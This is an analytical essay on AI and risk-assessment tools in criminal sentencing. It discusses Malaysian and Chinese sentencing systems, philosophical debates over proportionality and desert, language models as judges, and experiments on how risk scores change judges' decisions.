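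The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes the first case. Christopher Divingson Moinol, 26 and unemployed, pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for a good-behavior bond. The prosecution wanted a prison term that would deter others, because the offense was rampant in Sabah. The magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, typed in the weight of the drug and Moinol's previous convictions, occupation, marital status and age. The screen showed a recommendation of nine months in prison, with an estimated probability of 52.56 percent. She let both sides respond, then sentenced him to nine months.

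The second man, Denis Modili, was a 43-year-old father of seven who had 0.01 grams. The tool recommended ten months, and the magistrate gave him twelve. According to AI Atlas' *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), the court wanted to send a clear message to offenders and would-be offenders. The High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why.

Moinol had sixteen times as much of the drug as Modili but got the lower recommendation. Modili's record may explain this, since *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (New Straits Times, 2020) reports that he was already serving eight months for another drug case. If so, the model gave his record more weight than the amount he possessed, which reflects a contestable view of desert. Outsiders can't easily check this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, Khong and Ho (2022) had to hypothesize about the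 tool's components from what the judgment in Modili's case disclosed. The meaning of the 52.56 percent is also unclear. If it is the model's estimate of the chance that a judge would pass that sentence, nine months was only slightly more likely than not.

Accounts of the inputs differ. AI Atlas lists age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity. The Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak gave Liew a list that includes gender and past acquittals (*How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*). An acquittal is no reason to blame anyone, so if a model lengthened a sentence because of one, no theory of desert would justify it. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that the company removed race from the formula.

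### How Malaysian judges use the recommendations

The recommendations do not bind judges, who often depart from them. Chandran cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, which found that judges followed the tool in a third of the cases. Some reduced the suggested sentence because of mitigating facts, and others raised it because it would not deter enough.

Courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the tool in mid-2021 for 20 types of crime. AI Atlas reports that the version for Peninsular Malaysia derives its recommended range from sentences in Sabah and Sarawak. It therefore shows a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur what judges in those two states would do. In one Kuala Lumpur assault case, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800.

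Ismail, who defended both men in the first hearings, thinks the freedom to depart from the recommendation means less for inexperienced magistrates. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told Chandran. A judge who follows the tool also seems unlikely to be overturned. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan upheld a ten-month sentence for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, the same sentence the tool had recommended. The defendant argued that the recommendation itself was excessive, and the court answered that the magistrate had applied the right sentencing principles.

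The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) reports that the tool was still spreading across the peninsula in mid-2025. As of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specifically about AI in criminal proceedings. The government is drafting a general AI law, which the digital minister expects to introduce by early 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). AI Atlas found nothing about criminal procedure in what the government has published about the planned law.

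### Deviation warnings in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have used sentencing software since 2006, when a district court in Shandong introduced a program. In a typical system described in AI Atlas' *China*, the judge in a drunk-driving case selects facts such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software displays the average sentence in similar past cases. Shanghai's High People's Court and the technology company iFlyTek developed the "206" system, which is trained to recommend sentences using the punishments and sentencing circumstances it extracts from past case documents. European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports that officials expect to use it in all of Shanghai's criminal cases.

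In Jiangsu province, the software also checks the judge's sentence. It predicts a sentence from the case file, compares it with the actual one and calculates a "deviance ratio". If the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, the system issues a warning. For example, if the threshold were 30 percent and the predicted sentence 12 months, an 18-month sentence would trigger a warning because it is 50 percent longer than predicted. Unlike a risk tool's threshold, which singles out offenders for different treatment, this one applies to judges.

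A system like this can detect that a sentence is unusual, but not whether it is deserved. Its warning appears whether the judge added six months out of prejudice or because the burglar had terrorized a child in a way the model doesn't record. It does not appear when a judge gives an ordinary sentence in a case that warrants an unusual one.

Chinese judges are formally free to disregard the recommendations. According to AI Atlas, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaffirm that the technology does not replace judicial discretion. Drawing on fieldwork, Luo (2026) reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that judges have less freedom in practice. When a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings, they must justify the departure to the court's leadership before they can proceed. One provincial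 high court called the change a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". In Virginia, by contrast, judges can ignore a recommendation for diversion without giving any reason.

Luo argues that the Communist Party has long regarded judicial discretion as a political risk, and that the systems serve control as well as consistency. No theory of punishment includes such control among its purposes. The systems seem likely to spread. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that courts in dozens more cities will adopt Shenzhen's AI system, although that system covers court work in general, not sentencing in particular.

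### Chiao's case for predicting typical sentences

The most developed defense of this kind of tool is *Predicting Proportionality*, by the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao (2018). It starts from the complaint that judges decide for themselves what sentence is proportionate, which leaves room for arbitrariness and bias. The problem is real, as shown by a Nebraska study that Ryberg (2023) cites in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*. One judge gave drug offenders sentences twice as long as a colleague did in similar cases, so at least one of them was getting the sentences wrong.

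Chiao proposes an algorithm that predicts what a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as proportionate. The judge enters the facts of the case and sees "a particularized snapshot of the central tendency" of past sentences. The prediction does not bind judges, who should set it aside in unusual cases and must give reasons whether or not they follow it, so that sentencing does not become "an exercise in rubberstamping". The new sentence then joins the data. Chiao expects sentences for similar crimes to cluster more closely around the average, partly because judges often don't know what sentences their colleagues give.

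Predicting the sentence a judge would give could serve proportionality better than leaving judges to work alone. Suppose a burglary deserves 12 months, and three judges would give 6, 11 and 19. The average of their sentences is 12. If judges err in different directions, the average of many sentences will usually be closer to the right amount than one judge's guess. This approach also doesn't require anyone to write down a formula for blame in advance. Chiao argues that it is consistent with particularism, the view that moral judgment depends on the details of each case and not on general rules.

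Chiao also thinks the algorithm is attractive when we are unsure what punishment is for. A judge torn between desert and prevention can at least learn from it how colleagues have usually resolved the conflict.

Under Chiao's proposal, a judge who disagrees with the prediction explains why in the judgment, where the defendant can read the reasons and appeal. In the Jiangsu system that Luo discusses, the judge explains the disagreement to superiors before issuing the judgment. If judges give in to avoid trouble, their sentences join the data too, and the next prediction will reflect agreement that the warnings helped to create.

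### When the usual sentence is undeserved

The Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg grants that the algorithm would make sentences more uniform but asks why that would be an improvement. The usual answer is that proportionality requires it, but a full theory of proportionality must also specify how much punishment each crime deserves. If the average sentence is not the deserved one, the algorithm moves judges toward the wrong sentence.

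Suppose five judges would give 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 months for the same burglary, and the algorithm narrows these sentences to 11, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 13. If the burglary deserves 4 months, the average sentence is 8 months too long both before and after the change. A man who would have received 16 months gets 3 fewer, while one who would have received 8 gets 3 more.

Ryberg considers the reply that a large excess is worse per month than a small one, which would favor the narrower range. He doubts that anyone can work this view out in detail. The view has some appeal, but the first weeks in prison may do the most damage, because that is when people lose their jobs, and this would count against it.

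The objection depends on nearly all sentences being too harsh. If the burglary deserves 10 months, sentences in the wide range are off by 2.8 months on average, and those in the narrow range by 2. By shrinking the spread evenly around an unchanged average, the tool never increases the average distance from the deserved sentence, and it reduces that distance wherever some judges are too lenient and others too severe.

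Ryberg's premise is common among retributivists, though. He cites several who think current sentences are much too severe, including von Hirsch, who held that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes. On that view, no court's records would show judges erring in both directions, with some sentences too harsh and others too lenient.

A defender could answer that equal treatment has value in itself, even when every sentence is too severe. Ryberg replies that we must combine this value with the value of giving people the right sentence. If equality always came first, a shoplifter would have to serve 20 years because an earlier shoplifter did. If the right sentence always came first, getting slightly closer to it would justify any amount of inequality between offenders. The remaining option is to weigh the two values against each other, and nobody has worked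 out how to do that.

This shows that the theory is incomplete, but a court deciding whether to adopt Chiao's algorithm may not need a complete one. If everyone is already over-punished and the average sentence stays the same, the tool makes punishment no worse overall in absolute terms, and giving equality even a little weight would favor using it. The theory's incompleteness matters when a tool also changes the average sentence, as it might when one region borrows another's sentences.

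Ryberg also considers the consequentialist defense that visible inequality undermines confidence in the courts. He points out that people may not notice unequal sentences unless the differences follow a pattern, such as harsher terms for a minority. A consequentialist may even want equally blameworthy offenders to get different sentences if one is more dangerous.

### The right ranking at twice the amount

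In an invented state, the courts have for years imposed exactly twice what each crime deserves, and a model learns from their records.

| Offense | Deserved sentence | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from a shop | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Burglary of an empty house | 9 months | 18 months |
| Robbery | 24 months | 48 months |
| Serious assault | 36 months | 72 months |

Ordinal proportionality holds perfectly, since robbers get longer sentences than burglars and two equally guilty burglars both get 18 months. Cardinal proportionality fails for every person in the table, and a negative retributivist would call half of the prison time in the state unjust. The model still matches the court records without error. A burglar who complains that 18 months is too long will hear, correctly, that it is the usual sentence, but this does not address whether he deserves it.

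Designers could train the model on the sentences that offenders should have received. Ryberg argues that this would improve sentencing, but that experts would have to reconsider a huge number of cases and courts would not accept results far from what the legislature has chosen. Ryberg sees a dilemma here, because the alternative of using actual sentences is practical but may not improve anything. The philosopher Frej Thomsen, who favors automated sentencing, avoids machine learning for a similar reason and would have people program the rules by hand.

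An easier fix in the invented state would be for the legislature to keep the model's ranking and halve every sentence it predicts. That takes one political decision instead of thousands of reconsidered cases, although Ryberg's point about acceptance still applies. It works only if the courts' ranking is right. If they had doubled the sentences for burglary but not for fraud, halving everything would leave fraud under-punished.

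### What past sentences are made of

Even a correct average would not show what offenders deserve, because judges don't sentence on desert alone. At the first hearings in Sabah, the prosecutor asked for prison to deter others, the defense asked for leniency, and Modili's magistrate added two months as a warning. A database would record Modili's sentence as twelve months, without showing that two of them were added as a warning.

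Suppose a judge thinks a drug offense deserves 8 months, adds 3 to deter others, and takes off 1 out of mercy because the defendant has young children. Another judge thinks the offense deserves 10 months and makes no adjustments. Both sentences are 10 months, and the model receives only that total from each judge. It can learn to predict the total perfectly without containing any information about how much of it is desert.

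The inputs don't show why judges chose a sentence. If married defendants received shorter sentences in the past, judges may have felt sorry for their families or thought them less likely to reoffend. Age is even harder to interpret, because youth can reduce blame but increase risk. If judges took off 3 months for immaturity and added 3 for risk, the data would show no connection between age and sentence, and the model would treat age as irrelevant. *Beyond black boxes and biases*, an abstract from researchers in Australia and Indonesia, makes the related point that AI systems weigh all the elements of a sentence at once, so the weighing is hard to assess or challenge.

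A judge who doesn't know which aims shaped the predicted sentence may count the same aim twice. If judges between 2014 and 2019 often lengthened drug sentences for deterrence, the ten months recommended for Modili already included time for deterrence. His magistrate then added two more months for it. If designers fed such sentences back into the data, as Chiao proposes, the next recommendation would be longer, and another judge could add more time for deterrence to that.

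Chiao could regard the mixture as an advantage because it reflects the judiciary's compromise between competing aims. That argument works when each judge has balanced those aims. But half the judges might care only about desert and give the burglar nine months, while the other half want to incapacitate him and give five years. The average would be 34.5 months, which neither group thinks is right. A tool that showed both clusters of sentences would at least reveal the disagreement.

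Some scholars of Chinese criminal law divide a sentence into punishment for culpability and punishment for prevention. Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* (roughly, "A Substantive-Law Approach to Standardizing Sentencing in the AI Era"), warns that an accurate prediction need not be a just sentence, and proposes building on this distinction. If judges recorded the two amounts separately, designers could train a model on the amount for culpability alone. The records would be only as reliable as the judges' accounts of their own reasons, but the model's target would at least represent desert.

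### Testing whether a sentencing algorithm is any good

Designers can test a forecast of rearrest by waiting to see who is rearrested, but no later event shows whether a nine-month sentence was right. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, examines three ways to decide which of two sentencing algorithms performs better and finds all of them inadequate.

One way to compare sentencing algorithms is by how closely their sentences match those of human judges. But if judges gave everyone twice the sentence they deserved, a model that did the same would get a perfect score. By this measure, no algorithm could score better than one that copies the judges, even if its sentences were fairer. If a biased judge gives 8 months where an unbiased one would give 6, the algorithm that gives 6 is better, but the measure favors one that gives 8.

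Another way to choose between algorithms is to prefer the one that better fits the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg thinks this is correct in principle but useless for now, because philosophers disagree about which theory is best and none of the candidates yields precise sentences. Retributivists have written a lot about how to rank crimes but little about how much punishment each deserves. Consequentialists usually lack the evidence to choose between a six-month sentence and a seven-month one.

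The last is to prefer the more lenient algorithm, on the assumption that courts punish too much. This works when one algorithm is milder for every offender, but Ryberg gives a case where neither is. One algorithm recommends 3, 6 and 8 months for three offenders, and the other recommends 4, 3 and 9. If each offender deserved 2 months, the first algorithm would over-punish by 11 months in total and the second by 10, so the second looks better. But if we square each excess so that large ones count for more, the totals are 53 and 54, and the first looks better.

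Ryberg is right that close comparisons like this need a theory nobody has. But he also accepts that we could easily dismiss an algorithm that recommended life in prison for every theft. We can also identify less extreme failures without a complete theory. An examiner could enter the same drug case twice, changing only the defendant's marital status. If the recommendation rose from nine months to ten for the single man, no theory of desert would explain the extra month. Anyone who defended it on grounds of mercy or risk would have to say so.

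In a later chapter, Chiao argues that we should compare computers with the sentencing we have, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a reply in the same book, accepts that small improvements are worth having but objects that we cannot recognize an improvement without knowing the ideal. This objection goes too far when a tool removes an obvious fault, such as a penalty for being single, but it is a good objection to the claim that greater uniformity is itself an improvement.

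### Language models as judges

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text instead of a table of cases and sentences. When asked to sentence a burglar, it may draw on judgments, news reports, statutes and fiction, so it is even less clear whose sentences it is predicting. Zhang and Xu (2025) argue that such models are technically consistent, but that this consistency has both good and bad effects and is different from social acceptance. Ryberg's objection also applies, since a model can give the same wrong sentence every time.

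In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The case was a simulated war crimes appeal in four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent closely.

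That result suggests that a language model might apply past decisions more faithfully than judges do, which is what Chiao wants from an algorithm. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the experiment concerned an appeal, not the length of a sentence. The experiment also did not vary how blameworthy the defendant was or how likely he was to reoffend. The trial of bail decisions in Dane County, in which a language model did worse than the human decision-makers, does not settle the question either, because it concerned cash bail.

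An experiment on desert would have to vary blame and risk separately. Researchers could describe a burglary that the man either planned himself or committed under pressure from a dealer he owed money, and state that his chance of rearrest is either 10 or 60 percent. They would put each version to the model many times and average the sentences. The results might look like this:

| | 10% chance of rearrest | 60% chance of rearrest |
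|---|---|---|
| Acted under pressure | 6 months | 10 months |
| Planned it himself | 12 months | 16 months |

In this table, greater blame adds six months to the sentence and higher risk adds four. A model that sentenced on desert alone would give the same sentence across each row, while one that sentenced only to incapacitate would give the same sentence down each column. The researchers would have to state the risk explicitly, because a model might otherwise infer that a man who plans his burglaries is more likely to commit another.

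## Whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh desert

Researchers could also run such an experiment on human judges and show a risk score to half of them. Suppose judges without a score give the burglar who planned the break-in six months more than the one who acted under pressure. If judges with a score add only three months for the planning, the score has made blame matter less. If they still add six months, the score hasn't reduced the weight they give to blame, even if it has made every sentence longer.

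A drop from six months to three would be displacement in the narrowest sense, in which the tool's aim crowds out another aim of punishment. Many critics mean something broader.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The historical claim is that decades of prediction changed what lawmakers, judges and the public mean by just punishment. To support it, a historian would have to show that the meaning changed after the tools arrived, and changed more where officials used them.

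The conceptual claim is that a court using risk scores at sentencing assumes that punishment exists to control crime, whatever the judge believes. Experiments can't settle this claim because it is about what the practice implies. It would be false if even one way of using scores made sense under another theory of punishment.

The psychological claim is that people who see a risk score give more weight to risk and less to desert. Of the three claims, this is the one that needs experiments, and it could be true even if the other two are false.

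### Harcourt and Eaglin on changed ideas of justice

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that the ability to predict crime reshaped ideas of just punishment, so that punishing people by their risk came to seem fair once officials could measure that risk. He wrote of this conception of just punishment that "it chose us", a line that Eaglin quotes.

Eaglin builds on Harcourt by tracing three ideas that she thinks sentencing technology altered, including rehabilitation. In the 1970s Robert Martinson and other critics argued that treatment programs had almost no effect on reoffending. Supporters of rehabilitation answered by showing that some programs did lower it, which made measuring risk central to their theory. Rehabilitation survived, but Eaglin thinks it now closely resembles incapacitation.

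Another is racial equality. Eaglin argues that this once meant confronting the causes of unequal punishment, but that sentencing guidelines encouraged officials to ask only whether courts applied the same table to everyone. She cites the legal scholar Albert Alschuler, who observed that studies praising the guidelines often showed only that courts had "more consistently applied" the guidelines' own standards. If those standards count criminal records, and the police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, a court that applies them consistently will still reproduce the disparity in its sentences.

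The last is dangerousness. Clinicians used to judge whether a person was dangerous, but research showed that they were often wrong. Researchers turned to risk, which comes in degrees and can cover any new offense. Arrests for minor crimes were also rising, especially in poor urban areas. As a result, Eaglin argues, a high chance of another arrest of any kind came to sound like a threat of serious harm.

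The account of dangerousness is the most convincing of the three, because a tool that predicts any rearrest gives a persistent shoplifter the same label as a violent man. The account of rehabilitation describes a change that could have another cause. Martinson's argument about whether treatment worked would have pushed supporters of rehabilitation toward measuring reoffending even if nobody had invented a risk score.

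Eaglin's history also includes a case in which designers limited the technology because of their values. Designers of sentencing guidelines in the 1980s could have used risk formulas that included age and employment. They chose criminal history instead, partly because both retributivists and consequentialists could accept it and partly because they worried that the other factors would build race and class into sentences. Eaglin argues that this restraint has since weakened and that sentencing now adjusts to the tools. But she accepts that many states never adopted guidelines, and that the guidelines alone cannot explain the preoccupation with reoffending. Those states offer a natural test, because if the preoccupation grew just as fast there, something other than the guidelines caused it.

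### What using a score commits a court to

Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, argues on conceptual grounds that sentencing with tools such as COMPAS presupposes a consequentialist view of punishment. The tools take account of education, family relationships and other facts unrelated to the crime, which a retributivist would not consider. She adds that the tools blur the line between deciding guilt and choosing a sentence, because a risk score lets a guess about future guilt affect the sentence for a present crime. Courts usually keep the two decisions apart, for example by telling juries to ignore the likely punishment when they reach a verdict.

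The argument works against a judge who adds six months because of a high score, but not against one who first fixes the sentence by desert and then uses the score to choose a treatment program. Limiting retributivism is a harder case. A judge who uses risk to choose between six and fifteen months has accepted crime prevention as one aim of punishment, but desert still sets the limits. Using scores to set sentences therefore implies that preventing crime is one aim of punishment, but not that it is the only one.

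Pruss also argues that the tools presuppose legal formalism, the view that the law has one correct answer that a judge can find by applying rules mechanically. This argument is less persuasive, because two judges who accept that a defendant has a 50 percent chance of rearrest can still disagree about what the law requires. The objection applies much better to systems that predict the sentence itself, especially when judges must justify departing from the prediction.

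Pruss does not take sides between theories of punishment. She acknowledges that judges considered the risk of reoffending before they had algorithms, and that how much difference the tools make is an empirical question.

### Five ways to reach a sentence

Suppose a judge sets a burglar's sentence by adding a part for blame to a part for risk:

sentence in months = b × blame + r × risk

Blame is the judge's rating from 0 to 10, risk is the judge's estimate of the percentage chance of rearrest, and b and r are the weights the judge gives to blame and risk. Few judges would describe their work this way, but the description separates effects that are easy to confuse. In this example, a judge without a score rates blame at 6, estimates the risk at 30 percent, and sets b at 1 and r at 0.1. A tool then reports a risk of 50 percent.

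| What changes when the judge sees the score | Months for blame | Months for risk | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the judge ignores it | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| The estimate of risk rises to 50 percent | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| The estimate rises and the weight on risk doubles | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| The estimate rises, the weight on risk doubles and the weight on blame halves | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| The estimate rises and the judge now rates blame at 8 | 8 | 5 | 13 |

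A judge who gives 11 months has changed their forecast but kept the same values. A judge who gives 16 months cares more about risk, but would still add as many months as before for a more blameworthy burglar. Only halving the weight on blame displaces desert in the narrow sense. That leads to 13 months, but so does rating the burglar as more blameworthy, so no one can tell from the sentence alone which happened.

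Stevenson and Slobogin worry that a "high risk" label can lead judges to assign more blame. As Giving Compass summarizes their argument, the label suggests that a person is inherently dangerous and can affect what the judge thinks of his character. If his age is the main reason for the label, the judge may blame him more because he is young.

Seeing a score may also lead judges to give blame less weight, because they may use fewer facts than they think. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a bail experiment in which a rule using only two facts best matched the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. If a judge relies on two facts and the score becomes one of them, it replaces another fact, which may bear on blame.

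### A poorer and a richer defendant

The most relevant sentencing experiment is by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*. They gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a man convicted of a drug offense and asked each to choose probation, jail or prison. In the four versions of the case, the man was either a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either included a risk assessment or did not. The assessment was the same for both men and put them at medium risk.

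Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision* summarizes the article and includes long extracts from it. It gives the probability that judges would choose jail or prison.

| Defendant | Without the risk assessment | With the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Richer | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient toward the poorer man without the assessment and toward the richer one with it. This result held when the researchers controlled for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. The assessment changed who went to jail or prison without making the judges harsher overall, since the average of the two men's figures, weighted equally, rose only from 52.7 to 52.8 percent.

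Skeem, Scurich and Monahan suggest that poverty may reduce an offender's blame but make the offender seem riskier, and that the assessment shifted the judges' attention from blame to risk. That shift would be displacement, or very close to it.

They also mention that stereotypes may have led judges to read the same score as a higher risk when the man was poor. If so, the judges could have kept the same weights on blame and risk and changed only their estimates of risk. Both explanations predict the sentences recorded in the experiment, so those sentences can't show which one is right.

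Even if the judges started to give blame less weight, retributivists would disagree about whether this was a mistake. Lewis would say that the laborer, who was poorer, deserved some leniency and that the assessment led judges to withdraw it. But the researchers remark that the laborer was arguably no less to blame than the technician for deciding to commit a drug offense. If so, judges without the assessment were already favoring the laborer over an equally guilty man, and judges who saw it favored the technician instead.

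The researchers chose a case in which either probation or confinement was reasonable, because wealth and risk could influence the decision most in such a case. They warn that the effect may be smaller in real courtrooms, where judges meet the defendant and have more complete files, and that it may not extend to other crimes or to people with low risk scores.

### Green and Chen's attempt to separate estimates from weights

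In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen tried to measure what the judges' experiment could not. Their 2,140 participants were ordinary Americans recruited online. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applications for government home improvement loans.

In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and some did not. Most made decisions, such as whether to release or detain a defendant, while a quarter estimated the risk instead. Green and Chen gave the two tasks to different people because asking decision-makers about risk would have made them think about it. They used the average estimate for each defendant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed. This let them compare decisions made with and without a score for defendants who seemed equally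 risky.

In the bail cases, the score made participants more sensitive to risk. Each 10-point rise in the estimated risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without a score and by 2.39 with one. Participants became less likely to detain people they thought were low-risk and more likely to detain people they thought were high-risk. Detention fell slightly overall, from 44.5 to 42.1 percent. In simulations, the greater sensitivity to risk widened the gap between Black and white detention rates by 1.9 percentage points.

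In the loan cases, the score made participants more cautious at nearly every level of risk. It lowered their average estimate of the chance of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, but they rejected about as many applications as before. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30 percent had an 8.7 percent chance of rejection without a score and an 18.8 percent chance with one.

Participants who saw a score gave more weight to risk, yet expressed less support for basing decisions on it. They did not seem to notice the score's effect on them. If judges are similar, asking them whether a score influenced them will not reveal much, which is a reason to doubt Judge Horne's assurance that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS.

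The method works only if the people making decisions held the same beliefs about risk as the people making estimates. Suppose everyone detains a defendant whose risk they put above 50 percent. Without a score, half of the participants put a defendant's risk at 40 percent and half at 80, so the average is 60 and half of them detain him. If a score leads everyone to say 60, they all detain him. Detention has doubled, although the average estimate and everyone's values are the same. Green and Chen report that their data rule out greater confidence as the explanation, but a narrower spread of estimates could still account for some of the increased sensitivity to risk in bail decisions.

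It would not explain the loan results, which are in doubt because only the people making estimates earned a bonus for accuracy. The bonus may have led them to follow the score more closely than the people deciding on loans, who would then look more cautious than they were.

Neither setting involves punishment. Participants weighed risk against a defendant's liberty in one and the benefits of lending to people with low incomes in the other, and desert should play no part in either decision. The experiment is decent evidence that seeing a score can lead people to give risk more weight. It doesn't settle whether judges would then give blame less weight, because a judge may be less willing to discount blame than a member of the public is to discount a stranger's liberty.

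### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite the trial in Dane County, which found no significant effect on errors, and the frequent overrides that Stevenson and Doleac studied in Virginia. The influence of Virginia's recommendations also declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually deferring more to the tool. In a 2019 laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

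These findings count against the idea that scores have taken over sentencing, but they don't rule out displacement. In the experiment with 340 judges, the assessment reversed whether poorer or richer defendants were more likely to be incarcerated, while the average rate of incarceration stayed the same. A field study that measured only the average would have found no effect. The Dane County trial did not test whether judges treated more and less blameworthy people differently, and judges should not do so at a bail hearing.

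Judges who override a risk score are not always doing so because of desert. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues (2025) on 62 bail judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. They may have used these facts to predict misconduct accurately, even though the facts seem to be about blame.

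Research on child welfare suggests that the effect may depend on the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If judges did the same, most medium scores would have no effect. In the judges' experiment, however, a medium score had a large effect, perhaps because a judge reading one short case notices a score that a busy caseworker would pass over.

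### The tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

A 2010 law required Pennsylvania's sentencing commission to develop a risk tool for judges, separate from the forecasts that the state's parole board uses. The commission introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. It scores people from 0 to 18 based on facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions, and predicts whether they will be convicted again within three years. Being under 21 adds 5 points.

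Judges never see the total score. An early version would have shown them the score and how it compared with other people's, but the commission removed the most controversial parts after receiving more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile. The final version prints "Additional Information" on the sentencing form if the person's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report, which might help the judge find an alternative to the usual sentence.

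For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. The commission's analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

The most common reason was that the judges found the tool useless. They had settled habits about when to order a report, and nearly half thought they learned little from the reports that they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so".

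Many judges also barely knew about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county used it. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

Objections to risk assessment itself were usually secondary. About half of the judges said that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity. Some worried about racial bias, and others trusted their own experience more. One said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most judges favored data in general, and many wanted more of it, including evidence about how different sentences affect reoffending. Four strongly advocated other risk tools, but only one of them regularly consulted this one.

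The interviews show that a legislature can require a tool without changing how judges sentence. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a judge sees a score, because this tool never showed one. Some of the judges served in counties where presentence reports already included a more detailed risk assessment, and judges typically said that even these reports had never dramatically changed their minds about a sentence. But Green and Chen found that people may not notice a score's influence. The sample is also small, and the judges who agreed to talk, out of the 86 Pruss approached, were probably more interested in the subject than most.

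The history of Pennsylvania's tool is better evidence for judging Eaglin's warning that risk tools deprive society of the language it needs to object to them. Community groups and civil liberties lawyers there objected at length, citing racism and stigma, and forced the commission to weaken the tool. The judges also easily explained what a risk score leaves out.

Yet many of these judges did not sentence on desert alone. Most told Pruss that statistical risk was not central to their decisions, except in sex crimes. They were interested in whether a defendant was escalating toward violence, had a job or used drugs. Each of these can matter to blame or treatment, but they are also standard items in risk tools, so a judge can ignore the score and still sentence people partly for what they might do.

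### Other explanations for the emphasis on risk

Judges weighed dangerousness long before algorithms existed, so a risk tool's effect should be measured against the sentence a judge would have given without it. In a survey that Skeem, Scurich and Monahan cite, eight in ten judges thought that both blame and risk should count at sentencing. If a judge would have added four months on a hunch about risk but adds five because of a score, the tool's effect is one month.

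Legislatures also had their own reasons for choosing incapacitation. Eaglin describes how states passed three-strikes laws and other long sentences for repeat offenders in the 1980s and 1990s, when fear of crime was widespread and cases of released prisoners who offended again were heavily publicized. On this account, politicians wanted to lock up people who might reoffend, and the tools became popular because they helped them do it. Harcourt's reply is that many of these laws followed statistical research that identified criminal history as the best predictor of crime. Both may be partly right, but Louisiana showed how much a legislature can do alone when it turned a treatment tool into a bar to parole without changing the score.

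These explanations seriously weaken the historical claim, which requires separating the influence of the tools from everything else that happened over fifty years. They weaken the experiment with 340 judges much less. The judges came from different jurisdictions and had different habits, but they were randomly assigned to see the assessment or not, so these differences should have been spread about evenly between the groups. Something about seeing the assessment changed their sentences. The evidence therefore supports the view that a risk score can alter who goes to prison in a close case. There is weaker support for the view that it does so by making blame matter less, because nobody has shown that judges' views of blame, rather than their estimates of risk, account for the reversal.

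A visible score may also expose an aim that judges used to pursue without saying so. If courts mention risk more often after adopting a tool, they may be giving risk more weight, or they may only be acknowledging the weight they always gave it. Paul Zilly's lawyer could challenge COMPAS's role in his sentence because the judge had relied on a document in the file, whereas an unstated belief that Zilly was dangerous would have been much harder to appeal.

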